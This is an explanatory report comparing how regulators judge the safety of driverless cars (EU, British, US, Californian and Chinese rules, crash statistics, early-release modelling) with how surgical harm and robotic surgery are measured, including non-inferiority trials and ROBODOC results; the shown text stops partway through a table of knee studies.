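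The European Commission's indicative limit for driverless vehicles is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that vehicles meet this limit by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 cars running ten hours a day. The Commission lets manufacturers use other measures if they can show the absence of unreasonable risk.

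The regulation is stricter about particular emergencies. If a pedestrian steps out or another car cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever it could do so by starting to brake within a tenth of a second and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, stopping this way takes a little under 20 metres, compared with nearly 28 for a human who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A manufacturer may use other values if it justifies them. The EU's numerical tests cover these individual emergencies but not how often a vehicle crashes overall.

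The EU also caps the number of vehicles a manufacturer can register under its small-series scheme at 1,500 of each type a year. This limits the harm a mistaken approval can do while there is little evidence from the road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, where the car drives itself to a parking space at no more than 30 km/h.

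### Britain's ten principles

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim matters because vehicles that drive safely could still add enough traffic to increase total harm.

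The government published a draft of the statement for consultation on June 17, 2026. Under the draft, the transport secretary would have to consider ten principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The right-hand column gives an example of a failure that each principle would cover.

| Principle | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Driving through a red light |
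| Keep control at all times | Braking hard for something harmless |
| Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Driving fast past double-parked cars outside a school |
| Adapt to road and weather conditions | Keeping the same speed in fog |
| Behave predictably | Stopping in moving traffic for no visible reason |
| Improve road safety for everyone | Fewer passenger deaths but more pedestrian deaths |
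| Interact safely with all road users, especially vulnerable ones | Passing too close to a cyclist |
| Interact safely with emergency services | Blocking a fire engine |
| Drive itself only within its design limits | Carrying on in snow that it wasn't built for |
| Suit the place where it operates | Relying on American drivers' behaviour in Britain |

This list would catch several faults that crash rates miss, including illegal manoeuvres that happen not to hurt anyone. It also rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any one group of road users.

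Choosing which human driver to use as the standard took years. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, set out three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some critics thought the standard too low, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

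The Act would allow a higher standard, but the government rejects one, partly because nobody has defined it and partly because asking for more than the UN rules do could delay the cars and their benefits. The first reason is weaker, because the government admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of a careful and competent driver either.

A separate consultation will cover how companies apply for authorisation. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

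### The United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how an automated system drives. A company whose car meets them therefore needs no federal approval of how the car drives before launch, although it may need a state permit.

A vehicle without a steering wheel or mirrors might not meet standards written for human drivers. Its manufacturer can then apply for an exemption, and the main kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA has also examined how 81 of its standards apply to such designs (*Technical Translation Research*, 2025).

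NHTSA's main power is over vehicles already on the road, which manufacturers must recall if they have a safety defect. US law defines vehicle safety in terms of protection from unreasonable risk, nearly the same phrase as in the UN rules, but NHTSA usually applies that standard only after launch, as in Waymo's school bus recall.

The US could adopt the global regulation, but Sidley thinks it almost certainly won't. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and "competent and careful" won't meet that requirement until someone defines a test for it. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

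California has the best-known state permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use, while the Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry paying passengers. When Waymo and Cruise received their first commercial permits in 2021, a company had to certify that it had concluded from its own tests that its vehicles were safe. That is a weak check before launch, but the state can withdraw a permit quickly, as it did with Cruise in 2023. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

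### China

China approves vehicles for limited use and then widens the limits. Cities license robotaxi services such as Baidu's, and in December 2025 the industry ministry cleared two Level 3 models for set roads in Chongqing and Beijing, at up to 50 and 80 km/h respectively. China also helped draft the UN rules. In January 2026 its representative told the drafters that China's regulation builds on the UN text but adds more detailed provisions, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The added detail should make the Chinese rules easier to check than the UN text, which leaves much of the method to manufacturers.

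The table compares the main systems.

| Rules | Check before launch | Standard for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An authority approves the type and audits the manufacturer | At least a competent and careful driver |
| EU 2022/1426 | An authority approves the type, mostly for up to 1,500 vehicles a year | No more risk than a comparable manually driven vehicle, with an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
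| Great Britain | Type approval, then authorisation by the transport secretary | At least a careful and competent driver, and safer roads overall |
| US federal law | The company certifies its own vehicle's equipment | No unreasonable risk, which NHTSA enforces mainly through recalls |
| California | State permits for testing, commercial use and paying passengers | In 2021, the company's own judgement that the vehicle was safe |
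| China | City licences for robotaxis and national approval of individual models | National rules that build on the UN text |

### How a regulator could check "careful and competent"

UN experts have been drafting guidance on how to apply the phrase. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that lets manufacturers choose the method, but they must explain it and allow for national differences. The proposal mentions reference drivers, data on how people drive and assessments of behaviour, with no presumption that any is better than the others. The forum may adopt the full guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)).

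Comparing a vehicle with a reference driver model is the easiest method to repeat, and UN Regulation No. 157 already does this for motorway systems. But the result depends on which model and which emergencies the authority chooses.

Crash data can't show how often careful people crash, because nobody can identify the careful people. Under the British draft, human data used for comparison should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published baseline doesn't meet that test, because it includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. Removing those drivers from the baseline could eliminate a small safety advantage, but would matter little for one as large as Waymo's.

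A regulator can also assess a car much as it would a learner driver. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. This standard is higher than passing an ordinary driving test, and a trained examiner can recognise it.

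An examiner can spot bad habits but can't estimate how often rare failures will happen. If an examiner rode in a car for 100 drives of 40 minutes and saw no serious mistakes, the 3/n rule would rule out only rates above about 3 serious mistakes per 100 drives, or one every 22 hours of driving. A human learner can pass after a single drive because examiners can assume a lot about people. For example, a person who stops for a pedestrian in daylight will almost certainly recognise one who is lying in the road. Cruise's car failed to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road, and an examiner probably wouldn't have discovered this on an ordinary drive.

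Authorities need to test driverless cars in situations that they choose themselves. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission proposal under which assessors may pick scenarios inside a car's operating conditions, at their edge or beyond them, and may run them in simulation. This would help most if the manufacturer didn't know the scenarios in advance. Another Commission proposal describes how to judge whether the manufacturer's tests cover enough, based on the driving environment, the skills needed, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. It says that no one of these is enough on its own.

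### What is lost without a number

The British government considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. A target would need a lot of evidence, and early fleets will be too small to provide it. Crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their records. Collision figures also arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle.

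These are good reasons not to require a crash rate before launch, when a company has almost no driverless miles to count, but weaker reasons for having no number afterwards. The transport secretary must report every year on whether the fleet meets the Act's aims, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether the roads are safer without comparing crash rates. If the cars turn out to be very good, early data will also be more useful than the government expects. Waymo needed only 5.4 million miles to show a significant difference in Atlanta.

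Without a numerical threshold, two authorities can apply the same requirement and approve cars that differ greatly in safety. Under Regulation No. 185, the less safe cars could reach other countries too, because countries recognise one another's approvals and a manufacturer could apply where the assessors are least demanding. Shared guidance and audits should reduce the problem, but they won't remove it while each manufacturer chooses its own method.

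A numerical standard would also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Suppose a car obeys every rule, drives smoothly and satisfies its examiners, but fails to see one motorcyclist in 50,000 at night. A behavioural test would probably miss this, while a count of motorcycle crashes across a large fleet would eventually show it. Regulators could also stop a fleet from growing if its rate of crashes that set off an airbag rose significantly above an agreed level.

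But whether a company meets a numerical standard depends on how its crashes are compared with those of human drivers. Suppose San Francisco required robotaxis to have 50% fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo would fail based on the IIHS figure for all police-reportable crashes (35% fewer) but pass based on its own figure for injury crashes (90% fewer). A law would have to specify which crashes count, which human drivers are the baseline, and who checks the mileage. If it left those choices to companies, they would pick the ones that suited them, as Tesla does when it compares its cars with the US average.

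Regulators would probably do best to judge a vehicle's behaviour and engineering before launch and measure its crash rate afterwards. Britain's Act allows this, and the UN rules already require manufacturers to report safety problems that occur on the road. To calculate crash rates, regulators would also need mileage from every company, which NHTSA still doesn't require companies to report.

### Whether to release cars early

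A stricter standard can also delay the arrival of self-driving cars, which can lead to more road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled US road deaths under policies that allowed the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They also varied conditions such as how fast the cars spread and improve. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all the cases they explored, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term it saved more in every case, and the difference could exceed half a million lives.

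A much simpler version with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. It assumes that human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year if they did all the driving. After release, self-driving cars' share of all driving grows by five percentage points a year until it reaches half. In the early case, the cars are 10% safer than people at release and steadily improve to 90% safer in year 11. In the waiting case, companies improve the cars privately and release them in year 11, already 90% safer.

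| Policy | Lives saved over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Release now, and the cars improve to 90% safer | 244,000 |
| Wait ten years, then release cars that are 90% safer | 99,000 |
| Wait ten years, and the cars then spread twice as fast | 144,000 |
| Release now, but the cars never improve beyond 10% safer | 31,000 |
| Release now, but the public rejects the cars after three years and accepts them again only in year 16 | 29,000 |

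In the first five years of the early case, the cars save only about 9,400 people, because there are few of them and they are barely safer than human drivers. Most of the benefit comes later, because by year 11 the cars do half the driving, whereas under the waiting policy they have only just arrived.

The case for early release therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve and the public continuing to accept them. Improvement is a reasonable assumption for a company that learns from its fleet, but an update can also make a car worse. Public acceptance is less certain. Cruise lost its permits after one crash and never recovered, although its suspension didn't stop Waymo.

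The regulator also has to know that the cars are 10% safer. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in RAND's earlier report on test driving. A regulator who set the bar there would rely on simulations and engineering evidence, and could easily admit some cars that were 10% worse than human drivers. A small error of this kind would cause few deaths in the early years, when the cars would do little of the driving, but the number of deaths would grow with the fleet if nobody noticed.

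Regulators can get some of the benefit with less of the risk by allowing a limited fleet in a few cities. The company gains road experience and the public has time to get used to the cars, while few people are exposed. The EU's cap and China's limited approvals work roughly this way. The drawback is slower adoption, which accounts for most of the lives lost in the model.

### How safe people want the cars to be

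People usually ask for more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of various sizes from either self-driving or human-driven cars. They then compared the risks that were equally acceptable for the two kinds of car. To be tolerated, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths or injuries. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth of the current one.

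Few people have a feel for risks of one in a million, and survey answers like these may not predict whether someone gets into a robotaxi. Most drivers also believe they are better than average, which may explain part of the demand. Regulators still can't ignore the answers, because public rejection could reverse the RAND result.

British research found more support for the legal standard of "careful and competent" driving. The transport department held six workshops in three places, where members of the public discussed what the phrase should mean. The UK government reports moderate support for it as a benchmark, and more once participants understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver. Many found the phrase ambiguous. Participants usually described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and rarely mentioned statistics.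 One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

The survey and workshop results are less contradictory than they look because people were answering different questions. Survey respondents were asked about numbers and chose very small ones, while workshop participants were asked about a kind of driver and were fairly content with a good one. Research by the consultancy DG Cities, which the government also cites, suggests that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase support, although safety wasn't a priority for many of the people it surveyed.

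Human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so Waymo already meets the survey's lower demand when compared with the average driver. No fleet has shown close to a hundredfold improvement. The dispute matters most for a company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. By RAND's reasoning, a regulator should allow those cars, but many people would object, and it would take billions of miles of driving to find out whether the cars were saving lives.

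## How often surgeons cause harm, with and without robots

Governments count road crashes and estimate how far people drive, so researchers can work out an average driver's crash rate. Surgery has no comparable public record, so researchers have to use patients' medical records, hospital bills and reports of faulty equipment. These sources lead to very different estimates of how often surgeons cause harm.

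### Harm among surgical patients

*Safety of inpatient care in surgical settings* (2024) examined a random sample of 1,009 of the 64,121 adults admitted for surgery to 11 US hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched each patient's record for signs of an adverse event, meaning harm from medical care rather than from the illness, and doctors decided which cases were genuine. Of these patients, 38% had at least one adverse event (95% interval 33% to 43%), and 16% had a major one, meaning that it caused serious harm, threatened their life or killed them.

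The doctors judged 123 of the 593 adverse events (21%) definitely or probably preventable, and another 230 possibly preventable. BMJ Group's *Adverse events affect over 1 in 3 surgery patients, US study finds* says that "a majority are preventable", which is generous because the share reaches 60% only if the possibly preventable events are included. The hospitals were all in Massachusetts, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

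Much of this harm would remain even with a perfect robot surgeon. About half of the events (49%) were related to the surgical procedure, which is roughly the most that better operating could prevent. Another 27% involved drugs, and only 26% of the events happened in an operating room.

### How much surgeons differ

For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons for a video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation done through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients, adjusting for each patient's risk.

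| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Average length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

A robot with a 9% complication rate would be much safer than the first group of surgeons but more dangerous than the second. However, each group had only about five surgeons, and the result doesn't prove that surgical skill caused the difference, since better surgeons may also work with better teams.

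Skill may not carry over between operations either. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) used ratings of surgeons' gastric bypass videos to predict how patients would do after a different weight-loss operation, sleeve gastrectomy. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom-rated. If a surgeon's skill at one operation is a poor guide to their results at another, a robot's record probably is too.

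In *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025) had trained raters watch videos of 30 operations in which surgeons used teleoperated robots. Leaving out instrument clashes and needles that drifted out of view, they found 538 errors, with a median of 13 per operation. Operations with higher skill ratings had fewer errors. Only three errors were major ones with consequences. These had a statistically significant link with complications, though a finding based on three errors is fragile. For broader counts of errors, the link fell just short of significance. The median skill rating was 32 out of 35, so the study does show how often good surgeons make errors.

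### Why there is no surgical version of crashes per mile

Gallbladder removal is one of the most common operations, and its most feared complication is a bile duct injury. The surgeon has to cut the short duct that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, which drains the liver. If the surgeon damages the main duct, the patient may need a second major operation to connect the liver's ducts to the intestine. Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, cite death rates of 4.0% to 6.5% within 30 days of treatment for such injuries.

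Injuries that need this repair are about the closest surgical equivalent to airbag deployments, because they are serious and usually recorded. Kalata and colleagues counted them in the records of Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The rate after laparoscopic removal fell from 0.3% in 2010 to 0.1% in 2019, and averaged about 0.2%. By the 3/n rule, a robot would need about 1,500 consecutive operations without such an injury to rule out a rate above 0.2%.

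Even this rate is harder to interpret than crashes per mile, because patients differ more than streets do. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) divided Medicare patients into three groups by their risk of a bad outcome. Bile duct injuries occurred in 0.15% of laparoscopic operations in the lowest-risk group and 0.33% in the highest. Other surgical harm varies with risk too. In Madrid's public hospitals, 20.6% of emergency surgery patients had an adverse event, compared with 12.4% of other surgical patients, according to *Surgery Is in Itself a Risk Factor for the Patient*.

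Surgical harm can also take months to appear, so Kalata and colleagues counted repairs for a year after each operation. *Prevalence and avoidability of surgical adverse events in a teaching hospital*, a Brazilian study, found that staff detected 52% of the harms only when patients came back for an outpatient visit. A developer that stopped counting when patients left hospital would miss much of the harm.

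The cause of an injury is often unclear. A surgeon may have misread normal anatomy, or inflammation may have hidden the ducts, perhaps because the patient waited too long for treatment. Medicare's bills don't record how inflamed the gallbladder was. Fault can also be disputed after a crash, but a fleet's crash rate can include every crash regardless of fault. Counting every death or complication after surgery wouldn't show how much harm surgeons cause, because some patients would have become sicker whoever operated.

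Finally, a surgeon who nearly cuts the wrong duct but notices in time has no reason to write it down. Of the 538 errors that Boal and colleagues counted, 279 had no consequence, and nobody would have known about them without the videos. Two trained raters watching the videos at first agreed on a median of only 35% of errors, and reached 90% after sessions to align their standards. An autonomous robot could log all its near misses automatically. Comparing that log with surgeons' written records would make the robot look worse than it is, much as comparing driverless cars' complete crash reports with police records makes the cars look worse than they are.

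### Whether the robot in the surgeon's hands helps

Surgeons also remove gallbladders with teleoperated robots such as the da Vinci. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of Medicare gallbladder removals done with robots rose from 0.1% to 5.2%. Kalata and colleagues compared 25,084 robotic operations with about a million laparoscopic ones. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and the reason for surgery, they found bile duct injuries in 0.7% of robotic operations and 0.2% of laparoscopic ones. The robotic rate was 3.2 times as high (95% interval 2.6 to 3.8). The overall complication rate was about 20.5% for both.

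Surgeons may have chosen the robot for difficult patients, which would make it look worse than it is, or for easy patients while they were learning to use it, which would make it look better. To reduce this bias, the researchers compared patients according to the share of gallbladder removals that surgeons in their region had done by robot the year before. A patient in a region with a higher share is more likely to have a robotic operation, whatever the state of their gallbladder, so the difference between regions works a little like random assignment. The estimated injury rate was then 0.4% with the robot and 0.2% without it. This is probably the better estimate, provided that regions that use robots more don't differ in some other way that affects injuries.

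Inexperience explains part of the extra risk. The robotic injury rate was 1.1% in the hospitals that did the fewest robotic gallbladder removals and 0.6% in those that did the most, but even 0.6% was about two and a half times the laparoscopic rate.

Mullens and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, used Medicare data through 2021 and found that the robotic injury rate was about three times as high in each of their risk groups. They take this as evidence that difficult patients don't explain the difference. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the ratios for the three groups probably come from a single statistical model that assumed the robot multiplies the risk equally for everyone. The ratios are nearly identical (3.14, 3.13 and 3.11), and each has an uncertainty interval as narrow as the one for all patients together, although each group has only a third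 of the patients.

Research with ties to Intuitive, the da Vinci's manufacturer, suggests the opposite. Abou Assali, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Intuitive, used the company's database of hospital records in *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy*.

| Source | Robotic | Laparoscopic |
|---|---|---|
| Kalata and colleagues, adjusted for patients' recorded risks | 0.7% | 0.2% |
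| Kalata and colleagues, based on regional robot use | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mullens and colleagues | 0.72% | 0.23% |
| Abou Assali and colleagues | None in 23,684 operations | 0.016% (15 in 93,087) |

The laparoscopic rate in Intuitive's database is less than a tenth of the Medicare rate. Patients in Intuitive's database were younger, with a mean age of 50, and all had planned operations, but Kalata and colleagues found more bile duct injuries in planned operations than in urgent ones. The gap more likely arises because the database misses many injuries, such as those that surgeons discover or repair later at another hospital. By the 3/n rule, zero injuries in 23,684 operations is also compatible with a rate of up to 0.013%, just below the laparoscopic rate.

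Abou Assali and colleagues reasonably object that the Medicare study ignored conversions. When a laparoscopic operation goes badly, the surgeon may switch to open surgery through a large cut, and the records may then count it as an open operation. Surgeons make this switch about half as often in robotic operations, so more of the difficult cases would stay in the figures for robotic surgery.

As a rough calculation, suppose surgeons convert 5% of laparoscopic operations and 2.5% of robotic ones to open surgery, and the converted operations have the 2.9% injury rate that Kalata and colleagues found for open surgery. Counting conversions under the method the surgeon started with would raise the laparoscopic rate from 0.2% to about 0.34%. The robotic rate would rise from 0.7% to about 0.76%, or from 0.4% to 0.46% by the regional method. The robotic rate would still be higher, but by the regional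 method the difference would be only about a third, and a higher injury rate among converted operations would narrow the gap further.

Experienced surgeons also report better results. Mukadam, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, cite series of more than 4,000 robotic operations with major injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1%. These rates show what experienced surgeons can achieve with the robot, whereas the Medicare figures show the results of surgeons in general. The robot probably increased bile duct injuries as US surgeons adopted it, though the size of the increase is uncertain, and there is no good evidence that it reduces them. Mukadam and colleagues see a role for it in difficult cases but don't recommend it as a routine replacement for laparoscopy.

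A developer of an autonomous gallbladder robot should therefore compare it with laparoscopic surgery. If the robot injured the bile duct in 0.4% of patients, it could match surgeons using the da Vinci and still cause this injury twice as often as surgeons performing the standard operation.

### Randomised trials

Randomly assigning patients to robotic or laparoscopic surgery would remove most of these doubts, but bile duct injuries are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect a difference reliably. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the injury rate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

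Trials are more practical where complications are common. Kalata and colleagues report that two trials, ROLARR in rectal cancer (2017) and RIVAL in groin hernia repair (2020), found no difference in outcomes between robotic and laparoscopic surgery. ROLARR mainly tested whether the robot reduced conversions to open surgery. The trials may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, so they don't show that the methods are equal, but they don't support the idea that a more dexterous tool is enough to make surgery safer.

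Surgeons who use robots tend to be more positive about them. Chen, Wang and colleagues surveyed 55 members of a surgical society's robotics committee for *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (2025). On a four-point scale, the members rated the robot 3.65 for complications during surgery and laparoscopy 3.18. People who join a robotics committee probably like robots, and their ratings are impressions rather than counts of injured patients.

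### What the FDA's reports can show

The FDA's MAUDE database contains reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, manufacturers, importers and facilities that use the devices must file reports, while health professionals and patients may file them voluntarily.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) covers 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, which include 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Pieces of burnt or broken instruments falling into the patient made up 14.7% of the reports, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, and electrical arcing made up 10.5%. In about a tenth of cases, the surgical team had to restart the robot, switch to another method or postpone the operation. One surgeon told Chen's team about restarting the whole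 system "while the instruments were in the patient".

The reports are useful for learning how robots fail, but not how often. The database doesn't include the number of operations, so a robot with more reports may have been used in more operations. Crash counts without mileage have the same problem. Even with the number of operations, comparing robots would be misleading if one hospital reported every broken instrument and another reported only deaths. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) Data Sources and Disclaimers* warns against using the reports to calculate a product's rate of adverse events or to compare products.

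Researchers have calculated a rate anyway, using an estimate of 1.75 million robotic operations from 2000 to 2013. From 2007, the rate of reported deaths and injuries was about 83 per 100,000 operations, or less than 0.1%. The Massachusetts researchers found major harm in 16% of surgical patients, nearly 200 times the robotic rate. The two rates are not comparable, because the robotic rate counts only harm that somebody linked to the device and reported, while the Massachusetts rate includes harm from any part of a patient's hospital care.

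Reports to authorities miss most harm even when no robot is involved. *Frequency and content analysis of adverse event reports in surgical centers* counts 163 reports from 151,293 operations at eight Brazilian hospitals, or about 11 per 10,000. Researchers who read patients' records at the Brazilian teaching hospital found surgical adverse events in 21.8% of patients, again about 200 times the reported rate.

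An adverse event report also doesn't establish that the robot was to blame. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* describes a report in which the surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died. The surgeon might have made the same mistake without a robot.

Researchers can calculate a rate of harm from Medicare's bills because hospitals bill for every operation, including those that go well. To calculate an autonomous robot's rate, its developer would have to record every operation the robot started, including those that a surgeon took over, and follow the patients long enough to find late injuries.

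## Robots that carry out a surgeon's plan on their own: bone, prostate and eye

ROBODOC, the first robot in orthopaedic surgery, arrived in 1992 and milled bone with no hand on the tool, following a plan the surgeon had approved. Other machines now remove prostate tissue with a jet of water or cut the lens of the eye with a laser in much the same way. Gumbs and colleagues point out that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned. Given the same plan and the same anatomy, the machine makes the same cuts, so its trial results go out of date more slowly than the record of a driving model that engineers keep retraining.

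Researchers have also compared some of these robots with surgeons in randomised trials, so the results don't depend on which patients surgeons choose for the robot.

### From scan to cut

*THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how TSolution One, the successor to ROBODOC, prepares a knee for an artificial joint. The patient first has a CT scan in slices less than 3 millimetres thick. The surgeon then spends 15 to 20 minutes at a workstation, placing virtual implants on a 3D model of the patient's bones.

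The plan describes cuts in the coordinates of the scan, so the robot has to locate the real bones in those coordinates, a step called registration. The team pins the thigh bone and shin bone to a frame attached to the robot, the surgeon records the position of landmarks on the exposed bone, and the software matches those points to the scan. Any error in the match carries over into every cut, so if it is 3 millimetres off, the robot will mill the planned shape 3 millimetres out of position.

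Once the surgeon starts it, the robot makes all the planned cuts while water cools the bone and clears debris. Monitors detect bone movement, and the surgeon can stop the cutter with an override button. The other two machines follow a similar sequence.

| Step | Knee: TSolution One | Prostate: AquaBeam | Eye: cataract laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | CT scan before the operation | Live ultrasound during it | Scan of the eye during it |
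| Plan | The surgeon positions virtual implants | The surgeon marks the tissue to remove | The surgeon sets the position of the cuts |
| Alignment | Pins, a frame and landmarks on the bone | A rigid arm locks the probe in place | The laser docks onto the eye |
| Automatic step | Milling the bone | Cutting with a water jet | Opening the lens capsule and breaking up the lens |
| Left to the surgeon | Fitting the implants and closing the wound | Stopping the bleeding | Removing the lens and inserting an artificial one |

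TSolution One's main weakness is that it cannot tell bone from muscle or tendon. It cuts whatever lies in the planned space, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of the way or stop the machine. A trial of such a robot therefore measures how the robot and the supervising surgeon perform together, just as the crash rate of cars with driver assistance reflects both the system and the driver.

### How a trial shows that a robot is no worse

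A robot doesn't have to beat surgeons to be useful. It might be quicker, spare patients one particular side effect, or work in a hospital that has no expert. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is at most slightly worse. Before the trial, researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall they are willing to accept. They then randomly assign patients to the robot or to surgeons, and calculate a 95% interval for the difference between the two complication rates:

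(r − s) ± 1.96 × √( r(1 − r)/n + s(1 − s)/n )

Here r is the robot's complication rate, s is the surgeons' rate and n is the number of patients in each group. The robot passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin. The table shows the results of this rule for three invented trials, with differences in percentage points.

| Patients per group | Surgeons' rate | Robot's rate | Difference (95% interval) | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points |
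|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 10% | 0 (−5.9 to 5.9) | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 0 (−2.6 to 2.6) | Pass | Pass |
| 1,000 | 10% | 15% | 5 (2.1 to 7.9) | Pass | Fail |

In the first trial the two rates are identical, but the robot fails at the 5-point margin because 200 patients per group are too few to rule out a difference that large. A robot can therefore fail even when a trial finds no significant difference.

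The third trial shows the danger of a wide margin. Its whole interval is above zero, which is strong evidence that the robot harms more patients than surgeons do, about 50 more in every 1,000. The robot still passes with a margin of 10 points, so its developer can truthfully call it "non-inferior".

Wide margins are most dangerous for rare complications. Surgeons injure the bile duct in about 0.2% of keyhole gallbladder removals. With a margin of one percentage point, a robot that injured 1% of patients, five times as many, would pass a large enough trial.

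Developers also have a financial reason to prefer a wide margin, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. If the true complication rate is 10% in both groups, a trial with an 80% chance of passing needs about 140 patients per group at a margin of 10 points, 565 at 5 points and 3,500 at 2 points.

Carelessness also favours the robot in a trial designed to show that it is no worse than ordinary surgery. If some patients assigned to the robot have ordinary surgery instead, the two groups become more alike, which makes that easier to show. The same mistake would make it harder to show that the robot is better.

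### ROBODOC and TSolution One

The most worrying trial of a bone-milling robot is reported in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003), which randomly assigned 154 patients to have a hip replaced by hand or with ROBODOC and followed them for two years.

| Result | ROBODOC | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
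| Average error in the angle of the implant's stem | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Hip dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Repeat surgery for dislocation or a severe limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

ROBODOC was more accurate, and its patients scored better on at least one of two hip-function scales at six and twelve months. By two years the scores were the same, but the robot's patients had had far more dislocations, about one extra for every seven patients. In each repeat operation, surgeons found a torn tendon in a muscle that stabilises the hip. Honl and colleagues believe muscle damage caused the dislocations.

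The robot also failed during 13 of its 74 planned operations, and surgeons finished those by hand. The dislocation rate leaves these patients out, but a fairer comparison would count them in the robot's group, since a hospital that buys the robot will have such failures too. Even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the robot's rate would be 11 of 74, or 15%, still four times the rate for surgery by hand.

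ROBODOC may prevent cracks in the thigh bone, which can occur when surgeons shape the inside of the bone by hand with a rasp. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review of hip trials, describes a study with five such fractures in the hand-rasping group, a statistically significant difference from ROBODOC. This advantage doesn't offset an 18% dislocation rate.

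In the knee, the robot has looked safer, but it has caused more injuries than robots that leave the tool in the surgeon's hand. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies, including four randomised trials, all of which used ROBODOC.

| Year | Robot and manual groups | Problems in the robot group |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 32 and 30 | Five injuries, including a torn tendon and two fractures |
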